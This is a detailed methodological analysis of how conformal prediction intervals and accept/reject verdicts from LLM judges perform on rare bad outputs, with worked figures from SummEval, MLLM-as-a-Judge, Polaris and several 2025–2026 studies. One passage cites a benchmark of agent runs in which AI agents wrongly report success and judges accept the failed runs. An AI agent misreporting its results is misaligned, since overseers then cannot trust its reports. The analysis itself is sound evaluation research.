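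SummEval also had its experts revisit some of their scores. An expert had to recheck a score if it was more than two points away from another expert's and the other two experts were within a point of each other. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71. When most scores are 5s, a lone outlier is nearly always low, so this check mostly applies to low scores. It can correct careless 1s, but it can also lead a rater to raise a 1 that was right. The experts could see each other's scores, and the paper acknowledges that this might pull them towards the average.

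Merging levels, by contrast, enlarges the bottom stratum. In MLLM-as-a-Judge, combining levels 1 and 2 raises it from 641 items to 1,348, or 23.6% of the data. If "bad" means 3 or lower, the share is 45.7%. A claim that a benchmark has few bad outputs is therefore incomplete without the cut-off for "bad".

Merging levels 1 and 2 makes calibration easier, but the coverage guarantee then holds only on average across the merged group. Level 1 makes up 47.6% of that group, so by the bound from the previous section, 90% coverage of the group allows coverage as low as 79% for the items people rated 1.

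### Wrong labels in a small stratum

Rater mistakes make up a larger share of the bottom level when that level is small. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are truly bad, and raters give the lowest label to all 200 but also, by mistake, to 1% of the other 9,800. The bottom level then has 298 outputs, and 98 of them (33%) are mislabeled. In a benchmark where 11.2% of the labels are at the bottom, the same mistake rate would make only about 8% of the bottom labels wrong.

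These mistakes usually make the threshold for label 1 too large. With 298 calibration items and a 90% target, the threshold is the 270th smallest residual. Suppose 200 of the items are truly bad and the judge scores them all below 4, while the other 98 are good outputs mislabelled 1 and score above 4. The truly bad outputs then have the 200 smallest residuals, so the 270th belongs to a mislabelled good output. The threshold is therefore more than 3, and every output with a judge score of 4 or less has label 1 in its prediction set. A judge that is better at recognizing good outputs gives the mislabelled ones higher scores, which makes the threshold even larger.

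More generally, suppose a share ε of the bottom labels is wrong and those items have the largest residuals. In a large calibration set, the threshold then covers a share (1 − α)/(1 − ε) of the truly bad outputs, up to 100%. For a 90% target, 8% wrong labels raise coverage of the truly bad outputs to about 98%. If 10% or more of the labels are wrong, the threshold covers all the truly bad outputs, and almost every prediction set may include the label 1.

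The opposite mistake, rating a bad output too high, is more dangerous. Suppose 60 of the 200 bad outputs are fluent answers with a false claim, and both the rater and the judge give them a 4. The bottom level then has only the 140 obvious failures, and its threshold covers 90% of those, or 126. If the threshold is too small to include label 1 when the judge gives a 4, the sets include label 1 for only 126 of the 200 truly bad outputs, or 63%. A test set with the same kind of mistakes would still show 90% coverage at the bottom level, because the guarantee applies only to the labels raters gave. Kumar and colleagues warn that conformal prediction cannot correct a systematic bias in its annotations.

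Asking a second person to rate everything in the bottom level can remove most of the good outputs wrongly labelled as bad, with relatively few extra ratings. In the example, this takes 298 extra ratings, and a second rater with the same independent 1% mistake rate would leave about one wrong label instead of 98. This doesn't correct bad outputs labelled as good, and it can make the bottom level too easy if the second rater removes the less obvious failures. MLLM-as-a-Judge has one annotator per item, so we can't estimate how common either mistake is from its labels alone.

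### Benchmark shares and shares in use

A table that counts the labels at each level by system, source document and rater shows where each label is concentrated. In SummEval, it would show how many of the lowest consistency scores come from the two weak systems. If most do, a threshold for label 1 largely reflects how a judge scores those two systems' mistakes. All 1,600 summaries come from 100 articles, so a random split will usually put summaries of the same article in both the calibration set and the test set. Good coverage on the test set is therefore weaker evidence about new articles than the number of summaries suggests.

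A benchmark's label counts do not measure what share of outputs will be bad in use. SummEval's summaries come from systems that date from 2020 or earlier, and the share of bad summaries depended on which systems its creators included. ReFeR's developers selected the 500 images in its subset to have an even spread of ratings. Outputs in use may also differ from those in the benchmark. Sheng and colleagues calibrated intervals on SummEval and tested them on DialSumm, which uses the same four criteria. On the consistency criterion, the unrounded intervals contained only 18% to 24% of the human labels, against a target of 90%. They also report that coverage was often higher when the calibration labels were less skewed.

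To estimate the share of bad outputs a system produces in use, a developer has to draw a random sample of current outputs and have people rate them. The estimate will be rough if bad outputs are rare. For example, if 10 outputs in a sample of 500 are bad, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 1% to almost 4%.

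## Experiments on prediction intervals for judges

Four studies have built conformal intervals around the scores of real judges, mostly with a 90% coverage target. Only Kumar and colleagues report coverage separately for each human label, and their unrounded intervals did not contain the human label for almost half of the worst answers.

### Coverage at each quality level

Kumar and colleagues randomly split the MLLM-as-a-Judge items into calibration and test halves ten times. They used the log-probabilities that the judge gave to each of the five possible ratings when it wrote its score, rather than the score itself. Their preferred method, R2CCP, trains a small neural network on human-labelled items to turn these five numbers into a curve over the rating scale that is high where the human label is likely to be. The interval for a new answer covers the part of the scale where the curve is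 above a cut-off determined by the calibration items.

The table shows the results for LLaVA-Critic 7B on one test half. An interval's width is its upper end minus its lower end, so an interval that spans the whole scale is 4 points wide. The number of misses follows from the coverage and the number of items.

| Human label | Test items | Coverage before rounding | Misses before rounding | Coverage after rounding | Mean width after rounding |
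|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 334 | 53.0% | 157 | 88.9% | 3.75 |
| 2 | 360 | 86.9% | 47 | 100% | 3.79 |
| 3 | 637 | 99.7% | 2 | 100% | 3.75 |
| 4 | 880 | 98.2% | 16 | 100% | 3.65 |
| 5 | 648 | 92.4% | 49 | 99.2% | 3.58 |

Before rounding, overall coverage was about 90.5%, slightly above the target. The bottom level had 12% of the test items but 58% of the misses. Its coverage was 53% on 334 items, which is more than 20 standard deviations below what a true coverage of 90% would produce, so chance cannot explain it.

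Kumar and colleagues attribute the problem to the judge, which tends to give bad answers scores that are far too high. R2CCP itself probably contributes too. When the judge's probabilities carry little information about an answer's quality, the network can do no better than learn how common each label is. Label 1 is the least common in this benchmark, at 11.2%, so the curve tends to be lowest there, and a 90% target lets the method leave out about that much.

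A fixed interval from 2 to 5 for every answer, with no judge, would do nearly as well as LLaVA-Critic on the usual measures of overall coverage and average width. It would be 3 points wide and cover 88.8% of the benchmark's labels, but none of the 1s. LLaVA-Critic's unrounded intervals averaged 3.05 points and covered 90.0%. The widths are not strictly comparable, because an interval from 1.4 to 5 contains the same labels as one from 2 to 5 but counts as wider. Still, the judge's main contribution here was to raise coverage of the worst answers from zero to about half, which the usual measures do not show.

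### How rounding raises coverage

After rounding, coverage at the bottom level rose from 53.0% to 88.9%. That is too close to the 90% target to call a shortfall, although Kumar and colleagues treat it as a small one. With 334 items, a method with true coverage of 90% would reach 88.9% or less more than a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 92%.

The improvement came from making the intervals very wide. The mean width at the bottom level was 3.75, and a rounded interval that doesn't span the whole scale is at most 3 points wide, so at least three quarters of the intervals at that level ran from 1 to 5. Since 88.9% of these intervals contained the label 1, at most about 14% of the worst answers had an interval that contained 1 and excluded some other label. By the same argument, at least 58% of the answers rated 5 had intervals spanning the whole scale. An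 interval that contains 1 is therefore very weak evidence that the answer is bad.

The published formula for the rounding step doesn't match these results. It rounds both ends inward, which can only shrink an interval and can't change coverage. But across the ten splits, the average width rose from 3.05 to 3.60 points and coverage rose from 90.0% to 98.1%. An appendix also describes the step as only expanding intervals, so the experiments must have rounded outward.

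Kumar and colleagues took the adjustment step from Sheng and colleagues, whose experiments used a milder version. In that study, the SummEval labels are a third of a point apart, so full adjustment moved each end of an interval to the nearest label, by at most 0.167 points. Some ends moved outward and others inward, so average widths hardly changed. For R2CCP, coverage rose by one to four percentage points on SummEval, compared with eight on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

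Outward rounding works much like the crude remedy of raising the coverage target for all outputs. In the test half shown in the table, rounding left only about 42 misses among 2,859 items, or 1.5%. Even if all of them had been at the bottom level, coverage there would have been 87%. Actual coverage was only slightly higher because 37 of the 42 misses were at that level.

The remaining misses include many of the judge's worst mistakes. When LLaVA-Critic was off by four points, usually because it gave a 5 to an answer that the annotator had rated 1, the rounded interval contained the human label only 43.3% of the time. For four-point errors by Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 67.4% and 68.8%. Four-point errors made up 2.0% of LLaVA-Critic's scores, so they barely affect overall coverage.

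The width of an interval did not help identify these mistakes. LLaVA-Critic's unrounded intervals averaged 2.98 points wide when its score was exactly right and 2.89 points when it was off by four. If a developer sent answers with wide intervals to a human reviewer, the worst errors would therefore be slightly less likely to get reviewed than scores that were already correct.

### Judge bias by human label

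All three judges scored bad answers too high and excellent ones too low. The table shows the average of judge score minus human label.

| Judge | Human label 1 | Human label 2 | Human label 3 | Human label 4 | Human label 5 | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | +1.73 | +1.21 | +0.79 | +0.10 | −0.74 | +0.38 |
| Phi-4 15B | +1.98 | +1.13 | +0.34 | −0.35 | −1.04 | +0.08 |
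| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.89 | +0.43 | +0.23 | −0.15 | −0.87 | −0.05 |

Phi-4's overall bias was close to zero, but it overrated the worst answers by almost two points. Its average score was 2.98 for answers that humans rated 1 and 3.96 for answers they rated 5, a difference of less than one point, compared with four points in the human ratings. The difference was 1.53 points for LLaVA-Critic and 2.24 for Gemini.

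Some of this pattern is unavoidable. Scores can only run from 1 to 5, so any mistake on an answer rated 1 is an overestimate, and any mistake on an answer rated 5 is an underestimate. A judge that ignored the answers and averaged 3.5 would have a bias of +2.5 at level 1 and −1.5 at level 5. Phi-4's bias at level 1 is close to this. Annotator mistakes also add to the measured bias, since an accurate judge appears to overestimate a good answer that was wrongly labelled 1.

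Subtracting a constant from every score would not fix the problem. Lowering LLaVA-Critic's scores by 0.38 would remove its overall bias, but the model would still overrate the worst answers by 1.35 points and would underrate the best by 1.12 instead of 0.74.

Gemini has a smaller bias at level 1, so its intervals might miss fewer bad answers. We don't know whether they do, because Kumar and colleagues give coverage by human label only for LLaVA-Critic. However, they report that Gemini's rounded intervals contained the human label for 96.2% of three-point errors, compared with 91.5% for LLaVA-Critic and 86.3% for Phi-4.

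### Separate thresholds for each type of task

Kumar and colleagues set separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard tasks based on the type of task, not the human label. They grouped the task categories by interval width in a pilot run. Four categories with intervals narrower than 2.5 points became the easy group, four with intervals wider than 3.2 became the hard group, and the other six became the medium group.

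With LLaVA-Critic as the judge, the average rounded interval for easy tasks narrowed from 3.55 to 2.96 points, and coverage fell from 99.0% to 97.5%. For hard tasks, the average interval widened from 3.63 to 3.78 points, and coverage rose from 96.7% to 98.2%. Every group already exceeded the 90% target with a single threshold, so the new thresholds mainly removed unnecessary width from the intervals for easy tasks.

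This experiment doesn't test whether separate thresholds help with bad answers, because the study reports no coverage for the bottom level with the new thresholds. Narrower intervals on easy tasks could even miss more of the bad answers to those tasks, because these are still compared mostly with good ones.

The width of the intervals varies a lot between tasks. Before rounding, it ranged from 2.08 points for judging the look of images to 3.50 for questions about infographics. According to the paper's abstract, typical intervals cover about 40% of the score range on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. Those percentages appear to come from dividing the width by 5, although the widest possible interval is 4 points. Dividing by 4 gives 52% and 88%.

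### Narrow intervals on Polaris

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions with human quality ratings. LLaVA-Critic's unrounded intervals still had about 90% coverage, but their average width fell from 3.05 points to 0.68. Each Polaris label is the average of several annotators' ratings, converted to a whole number from 1 to 5, whereas each MLLM-as-a-Judge label comes from one person. The study concludes that the type of task and the quality of the labels largely determine the width of the intervals.

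Polaris also seems to have a very different distribution of labels. Kumar and colleagues call it "more balanced" without giving the number of captions at each level, but their accuracy figures imply that a very large share have the lowest label. LLaVA-Critic matched the human label on 99.6% of the captions labelled 1. Its accuracy at levels 2 to 5 was 12.9%, 32.1%, 64.2% and 27.8%. If p is the share of captions labelled 1, overall accuracy can be no higher than

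0.996p + 0.642(1 − p).

The reported overall accuracy is 80.9%, so p must be at least (0.809 − 0.642)/(0.996 − 0.642), or 47%. This minimum is possible only if all the remaining captions have the label 4. The judge's average error and the share of its scores within one point of the label suggest that p is nearer 60%. These estimates rely on rounded percentages, but counting the labels in the dataset would give the exact value.

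If the estimate is right, the narrow intervals mostly reflect the judge's ability to recognize very bad captions when there are many of them. They don't show that averaging several people's ratings made the intervals narrower. A better test of averaging would compare intervals based on one person's ratings with intervals based on the average for the same captions. Sampling Polaris captions to match the label shares in MLLM-as-a-Judge would separate the effect of the label distribution from that of the task.

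Two other results suggest that clean labels are not a sufficient explanation. At level 5, LLaVA-Critic matched the human label less often on Polaris (27.8%) than on MLLM-as-a-Judge (46.7%), and at level 2 it did about equally badly on both. Phi-4's intervals on Polaris were very wide, even though its labels were just as clean as LLaVA-Critic's. They were 3.60 points wide in a test on 924 captions and 2.96 points wide on the full set with its reasoning mode turned off.

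Polaris is a poor guide to rare bad outputs because its bottom level appears to be the largest. Bad captions therefore mainly determine a single threshold, whereas good outputs mainly determine it in a top-heavy benchmark.

### Opposite results on SummEval

Two studies applied conformal prediction to judges scoring SummEval summaries and reached opposite conclusions about fluency. Sheng and colleagues found that three judges' R2CCP intervals for fluency were between 0.89 and 0.95 points wide, and interpreted this as confident judging. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) found that the prediction sets for fluency contained between 4.76 and 4.99 of the five labels, and concluded that judges are unreliable on this criterion. (This is a different Kumar from the one who ran the experiments above.) Both studies included GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B.

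Gupta and Kumar used a subset of 240 summaries, from 30 articles and eight systems, and rounded the average human rating to a whole number. They asked each judge for a score from 1 to 5 with no explanation, and built the prediction set directly around that score, as in the ten-output example in the opening section. Sheng and colleagues asked for reasoning before the score and did not round the averages. More importantly, R2CCP learns from human labels, so its intervals did not have to be centred on the judge's score.

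Suppose people give 95% of summaries a 5, and the judge gives every summary a 3. The judge is off by two points on 95% of the summaries, so the 90% threshold is 2 and every set is 3 ± 2, which is the whole 1-to-5 scale. A method that learns from the human labels would learn that a 3 from this judge nearly always corresponds to a 5 from people. It would predict 5 every time, with an interval of zero width and 95% coverage. The judge's scores don't distinguish good summaries from bad ones, but the intervals around those scores make the judge look useless, while the learned intervals make it look almost perfect.

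GPT-4o mini's results fit this explanation. The table's error column shows the average distance between the model's raw scores and the human labels in the study by Sheng and colleagues.

| Criterion | Average error of raw scores | Width of R2CCP intervals (out of 4 points) | Size of Gupta and Kumar's sets (out of 5 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.79 | 1.97 | 3.17 |
| Coherence | 1.06 | 2.62 | 4.51 |
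| Consistency | 1.07 | 0.69 | 4.76 |
| Fluency | 1.98 | 0.92 | 4.99 |

The sets get larger as the error of the raw scores grows, even though the errors come from a different study with different prompts. The order is the same for Qwen2.5-72B. The R2CCP intervals are instead narrow for consistency and fluency, where most human labels are at or near 5, and wide for relevance and coherence, where the labels are more spread out.

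Sheng and colleagues also tested OrdinalAPS, which builds intervals from the judge's own probabilities without learning a new prediction from human labels. For fluency with GPT-4o mini, its intervals were wider than R2CCP's (1.78 points) but contained the human label only 13.7% of the time. The judge and the summaries were the same, so the difference must come from the method. The prompt might cause a steady two-point offset, for example if its instructions lead the judge to use a different part of the scale from the human raters.

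Gupta and Kumar suggest that judges struggle with fluency because almost all the summaries are fluent, which leaves little variation to detect. But low variation makes it easier to build a small set that contains the human label. A rounded label of 1 or 2 requires an average rating of 2.33 or less, at least 2.67 points below the maximum. Given the mean of 4.68 and the roughly 1,100 perfect scores, at most about 150 of the 1,600 summaries can have ratings that low. The fixed set {3, 4, 5} would therefore cover about 91% of the labels or more without any judge. The share may differ in the 240 summaries Gupta and Kumar used, but sets of nearly five labels suggest a badly placed score more than summaries that are hard to rate.

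### Whether refitted scores beat a constant guess

Sheng and colleagues also used the midpoint of each interval as a corrected score. For GPT-4o mini on fluency, this cut the mean squared error from 3.907 to 0.442. Predicting the average label for every summary might have cut the error as much, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that the corrected scores are more informative.

The mean squared error of that constant prediction is the variance of the human labels. The study doesn't report the variance, but its other results put a limit on it. If a set of predictions has a linear correlation of r with the labels, then

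mean squared error ≥ (1 − r²) × variance of the labels.

Even the best straight-line adjustment of the predictions leaves a share 1 − r² of the labels' variance unexplained, so that variance is at most the mean squared error divided by 1 − r². The tightest limit comes from another judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose midpoints had a mean squared error of 0.373 and a rank correlation of 0.39 with the same labels. If the linear correlation was similar, the variance is at most 0.373/(1 − 0.39²), or 0.44.

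So a constant guess would have a mean squared error of at most about 0.44, and GPT-4o mini's corrected scores, at 0.442, would be no better. The linear correlation could be higher than the rank correlation, since a few very poor summaries can affect it strongly. But even if it were 0.6, a constant guess would have a mean squared error of at most 0.58 and would achieve at least 96% of the reported improvement.

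One of the published figures for the raw scores is also probably wrong. A mean squared error can't be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, but the reported mean squared error is 3.907 and the reported mean absolute error is 1.977, whose square is 3.909. Rounding could explain this only if all the errors were almost the same size, which is implausible when the human labels vary. The argument does not depend on this figure, because the other two judges had similar improvements, from 2.843 to 0.373 and from 4.476 to 0.414.

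The corrected scores do contain some information about fluency. The midpoints of GPT-4o mini's intervals had a rank correlation of about 0.33 with the human labels, compared with 0.22 for its raw scores. This correlation is weak evidence about poor summaries, though, because it mostly reflects the order of summaries that people rated between 4 and 5. Sheng and colleagues don't report coverage by human label. The intervals could meet a 90% coverage target and still miss every summary whose fluency rounds to 1 or 2, since these make up less than 10% of the data.

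### Set size as a measure of difficulty

Gupta and Kumar recommend using the size of a prediction set to decide whether to trust the judge on a summary. If the set has one or two labels, the developer can accept the score, and if it has all five, a person should check it. They argue that summaries with large sets are hard to rate. But their method applies one threshold to every summary in a split, so the size of a set depends only on the judge's score.

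| Judge score | Labels in the set, threshold 1 | Labels in the set, threshold 2 | Labels in the set, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Scores of 1 and 5 have smaller prediction sets because the scale ends there, not because the judge's uncertainty is lower. Two summaries with the same score always get sets of the same size, even if one is easy to rate and the other is hard.

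The recommended rule would therefore be dangerous for rare bad outputs. With a threshold of 1, only outputs that the judge scored 1 or 5 have sets with two labels. If the judge gives a bad summary a 5, its set is {4, 5} and the developer accepts it. The rule is more likely to accept a bad output the more the judge overrates it.

Within a single criterion, larger prediction sets go with larger errors only weakly or not at all. The rank correlation between set size and error was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. The correlation across all judges and criteria was higher, at 0.576, but it pools combinations of judge and criterion that have different thresholds, and combinations with larger errors have larger sets by construction.

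Even these smaller correlations can arise if set size does not measure difficulty. If nearly all human labels are 5, a judge score of 5 is usually right, a 4 is usually off by one and a 3 is usually off by two. With a threshold of 2, the sets for those scores contain three, four and five labels. Set size and error then rise together because both depend on how far the score is below 5.

Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges tended to have large sets for the same summaries, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 for consistency, relevance and fluency. They take this as evidence that set size reflects the summary rather than the judge, but judges that give similar scores will automatically have sets of similar sizes. Showing that set size measures difficulty would require comparing summaries with the same judge score, which this method does not allow. R2CCP can give different widths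 to outputs with the same score because it uses all five probabilities, although its widths did not predict the largest errors on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

### When intervals miss the average target

Several methods fell short even of the marginal target. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, Boosted LCP covered an average of 86.3% of LLaVA-Critic's test items, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between splits. Sheng and colleagues found larger shortfalls on four sets of reasoning problems with about 200 items each. Before rounding, CHR covered 56% to 82% of the human labels, depending on the dataset, judge and prompt.

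Average coverage on the reasoning datasets may have fallen below the target because some methods used the same items to train a predictor and to set its threshold. A predictor makes smaller errors on items it has already seen, so the threshold comes out too low, especially when there are few items. Both studies describe only a calibration half and a test half, though some of the software may divide the calibration half internally. Reusing items is a more likely explanation than the one Sheng and colleagues suggest, that the datasets were too small for good calibration, because a small calibration set should make coverage vary more between splits without lowering the average.

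The theory in the earlier sections assumes a valid threshold. If a developer trains a predictor on the few available bad outputs and then reuses them to set a threshold for the bottom level, coverage can be far below the guaranteed level. The developer therefore has to split the bad outputs between training the predictor and setting the threshold, which leaves even fewer for each.

The CQR method reached 99.6% coverage on MLLM-as-a-Judge with intervals averaging 3.95 points. After rounding, every interval ran from 1 to 5, so coverage at the lowest score level was 100%, but the intervals gave no information about any answer.

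### Combining several judges

If judges make different mistakes, combining them might help with bad outputs that one judge overrates. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) takes a weighted average of the interval endpoints from three judges, then widens the result using a separate calibration set to restore 90% coverage. It tests this on SummEval and the same reasoning datasets as Sheng and colleagues, but reports only average width and marginal coverage, so it doesn't show whether the method helps with low-rated outputs.

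The marginal results also need checking. The figures for single judges are identical to those of Sheng and colleagues, although Liu describes giving each judge 40% of the data for calibration instead of 50%. Most of the combined figures are close to the average of the three single-judge figures. For fluency, the combined OrdinalAPS intervals covered only 53.3% of the human labels, although Liu proves that combined intervals should cover at least 90%. The final widening step should have prevented this, however good or bad the individual judges were.

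Kumar and colleagues found no benefit from a simpler combination. When they gave R2CCP the probabilities from all three judges, the unrounded intervals were 3.14 points wide on average, compared with 2.85 for Gemini alone. All three judges also overrated the answers at the bottom level, so combining them would not remove that bias unless the method learned to correct it.

The weighting in Liu's method could make the intervals for rare bad outputs worse, because it gives more weight to judges that have tended to agree with the others. If two judges usually overrate bad outputs and the third recognizes them, the third judge's lower intervals would get less weight.

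## Experiments on whether judges detect bad outputs

Many developers want a judge to accept good outputs and reject bad ones, and don't need an interval around its score. The judge's true positive and true negative rates measure how often it does each. Published true negative rates range from below 25% to about 90%, depending on the judge, the task and the prompt.

### Fourteen judges of feedback on student programs

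*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed et al., 2025) gave 14 language models 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students and asked each model to write feedback on the mistakes. The same 14 models then judged every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts checked the 5,973 pieces of feedback from six of the models and marked 453 (roughly 7.5%) as invalid because they gave incorrect advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

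Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, had the highest true negative rate (53.5%) but also the lowest true positive rate (83.8%). In a set of 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid, it would reject about 40 invalid items and 150 valid ones, so only about a fifth of its rejections would be correct.

Voting did not help much. A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. A "minority veto", which rejects feedback if at least four judges label it invalid, rejected 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

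The judges made too many of the same mistakes for voting to do much better. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback items (29% according to a figure caption). If each judge independently missed 75% of the invalid items, all 14 would miss less than 2% of them. Letting any one judge veto an item would catch at most 74% of the invalid items. It could also reject up to 42% of the valid ones, because all 14 judges accepted only 58% of those.

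Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar overlap with Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers and writes no explanation. They took its 84 most confident mistakes on rating-scale criteria and gave the same items to three language-model judges. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts; the rate would have been about 50% if their errors had been independent.

Voting looks better for estimating the share of a model's feedback that is valid. Across the six models, the largest error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge, 4.8 for the majority vote and 2.8 for the minority veto. The majority vote's error was 14.8 points before Jain and colleagues repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts. Such estimates can be accurate even if many verdicts are wrong, because opposite mistakes cancel out. If 75 of 1,000 items are invalid, the minority veto accepts about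 52 invalid items and rejects about 42 valid ones, so its estimate is off by only one point.

Jain and colleagues reduced the error further with a regression that estimates each judge's true positive and true negative rates (TPR and TNR) together with the share g of each model's feedback that is valid. It looks for values that explain how often each judge accepts each model's feedback:

acceptance rate = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR).

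The largest error was 15.8 points with no human labels and 1.2 points when the regression used human labels for five of the six models. With labels for one model, the regression roughly matched the best vote. Part of the improvement from one labelled model to five is automatic, because the largest error is taken over five test models in the first case and only one in the second. The regression corrects an overall pass rate and does not identify which items are invalid.

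### How common measures hide missed bad outputs

Suppose 7.5% of outputs are bad, and a judge accepts 96% of good outputs and rejects 25% of bad ones. Its accuracy is 0.925 × 96% + 0.075 × 25% = 90.7%. A judge that accepts everything would be 92.5% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, gives both kinds of output equal weight. It is 60.5% for the first judge and 50% for the one that accepts everything.

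Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what unrelated verdicts would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In this example, people accept 92.5% of outputs and the judge accepts 94.4%, so they would agree 87.8% of the time by chance. They actually agree 90.7% of the time, so kappa is (0.907 − 0.878)/(1 − 0.878), or about 0.24.

| Judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
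|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 92.5% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Accepts 96% of good outputs, rejects 25% of bad ones | 90.7% | 60.5% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.8% and 53.5%) | 81.5% | 68.7% | 0.22 |

Accuracy ranks the three judges in the opposite order from balanced accuracy. Kappa is correctly zero for the judge that accepts everything, but it is slightly higher for the second judge than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini detects twice as many bad outputs.

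Kappa also depends on how common bad outputs are. A judge that accepts 96% of good outputs and rejects 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.86 if half the outputs are bad, 0.73 if 7.5% are, and 0.30 if 1% are. A good judge can therefore have a low kappa when the labels are very uneven. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports this problem with its own judge, which had high overall agreement with human labels on two properties but low kappas because the labels were so uneven.

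Mean absolute error has the same weakness as accuracy. If people give 925 outputs a 5 and 75 outputs a 1, a judge that gives every output a 5 has a mean absolute error of 0.30 points. A judge that gives every good output a 4.5 and every bad one a 1 separates them perfectly, but its error is higher, at 0.46.

Correlation can make a judge look worse when human labels vary little, even if the judge's errors are the same size. If those errors are unrelated to the labels and have a standard deviation of one point, the correlation is √(v/(v + 1)), where v is the variance of the labels. The correlation is 0.79 with the variance of 1.62 in MLLM-as-a-Judge and 0.55 with a variance of 0.44, the upper estimate for fluency in SummEval.

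### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for choosing a judge to compare AI systems. If a share b of a system's outputs is bad, the judge rejects a share

TNR × b + (1 − TPR) × (1 − b).

The difference between a judge's rejection rates for two systems equals the difference between the systems' true shares of bad outputs multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1. This factor is Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so the two measures always rank judges the same way. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% has a J of 0.21, so if the true shares differ by 10 percentage points, its rejection rates differ by about two.

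Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 outputs, 83 of which violate a safety policy. Judge A catches 63 violations and wrongly flags 133 other outputs. Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy (90% versus 85%), but Collot and colleagues call Judge A, which has the higher balanced accuracy (81% versus 75%), the better choice.

The choice between the judges is closer than J alone would indicate, because J leaves out sampling noise. Judge A flags more outputs, so its flag rate varies more from sample to sample. At this violation rate, a real difference between two systems produces a gap in flag rates about 25% larger with Judge A than with Judge B, but the noise is also about 24% larger. A developer would need nearly the same number of outputs to detect the difference with either judge.

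Balanced accuracy also sets how much each kind of mistake counts when a judge is used to make decisions about individual outputs. With 917 acceptable outputs and 83 violations, a missed violation counts as much as about 11 false alarms. That weighting might suit a chatbot that gives medical advice but not one that suggests film titles.

Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations in which they used each measure to choose one of three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked five simulated AI systems in 75.2% of simulations, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. F1 is a common measure that ignores correctly accepted outputs when "bad" is the class of interest. They drew the judges' error rates at random between 0 and 100%, which makes about half the judges worse than guessing. Balanced accuracy's advantage could be different among judges a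 developer would seriously consider.

They advise developers to check both error rates as well as balanced accuracy, because two judges with the same balanced accuracy can make very different mistakes. Their argument assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every system, which isn't true if the judge favours outputs from related models. On a scale with several quality levels, balanced accuracy averages the share of correct scores at each level, so a rare level with noisy labels can make the result unstable. If the bottom level on a five-point scale has 10 items, changing one label or verdict there can move the result by about two percentage points, as much as 20 changes at a level with 200 items.

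### Newer judges on other tasks

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found far better detection with newer models. They tested 18 judges on 2,458 items. For each item, the judge had to decide whether a research report or a record of a coding agent's work met one requirement. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest balanced accuracy on research reports (94.7%), and GPT-5.4 had the highest on coding (89.4%). Human annotators averaged 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding.

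Since the true positive rate can't exceed 100%, the true negative rate is at least 2 × balanced accuracy − 100%. This lower limit is 89.4% for Gemini on research reports and 78.8% for GPT-5.4 on coding, averaged over types of requirement. Llama 3.1 8B was the weakest judge and was close to guessing on research reports. Every other judge had a balanced accuracy of at least 70.8% on coding, so each rejected at least 41.6% of the failures there.

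The task may account for much of the improvement. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous requirements, and checking one stated requirement may be easier than noticing any possible mistake in advice about code.

Newer judges do worse when an AI agent wrongly reports success. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language judges on 1,019 records of agents using computers and phones, 57% of which ended in failure. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. On 284 especially hard runs, the best judge's accuracy was below 70% and the average was 52%. Human annotators had initially disagreed on most of these hard runs, so some of the correct answers may be debatable even though two senior reviewers settled them.

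*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate both rates for four judges. People labelled 3,356 chatbot answers as consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights ("aligned") or not ("misaligned"), and about a third were misaligned. The judges received detailed instructions, either alone or with four examples.

| Judge | Aligned accepted, instructions only | Misaligned rejected, instructions only | Aligned accepted, with examples | Misaligned rejected, with examples |
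|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88.8% | 89.8% | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 82.0% | 93.6% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93.2% | 79.1% | 94.0% | 76.5% |
| Fanar C-2 27B | 99.1% | 25.7% | 97.3% | 45.2% |

Fanar's figures cover only about two thirds of the answers, because its provider's safety filter blocked the rest. The study also left out answers that people had labelled "partially aligned", which makes the task easier. When Raad and colleagues gave the judges those borderline answers separately, GPT-4o mini called 62.3% of them misaligned and Fanar only 9.2%.

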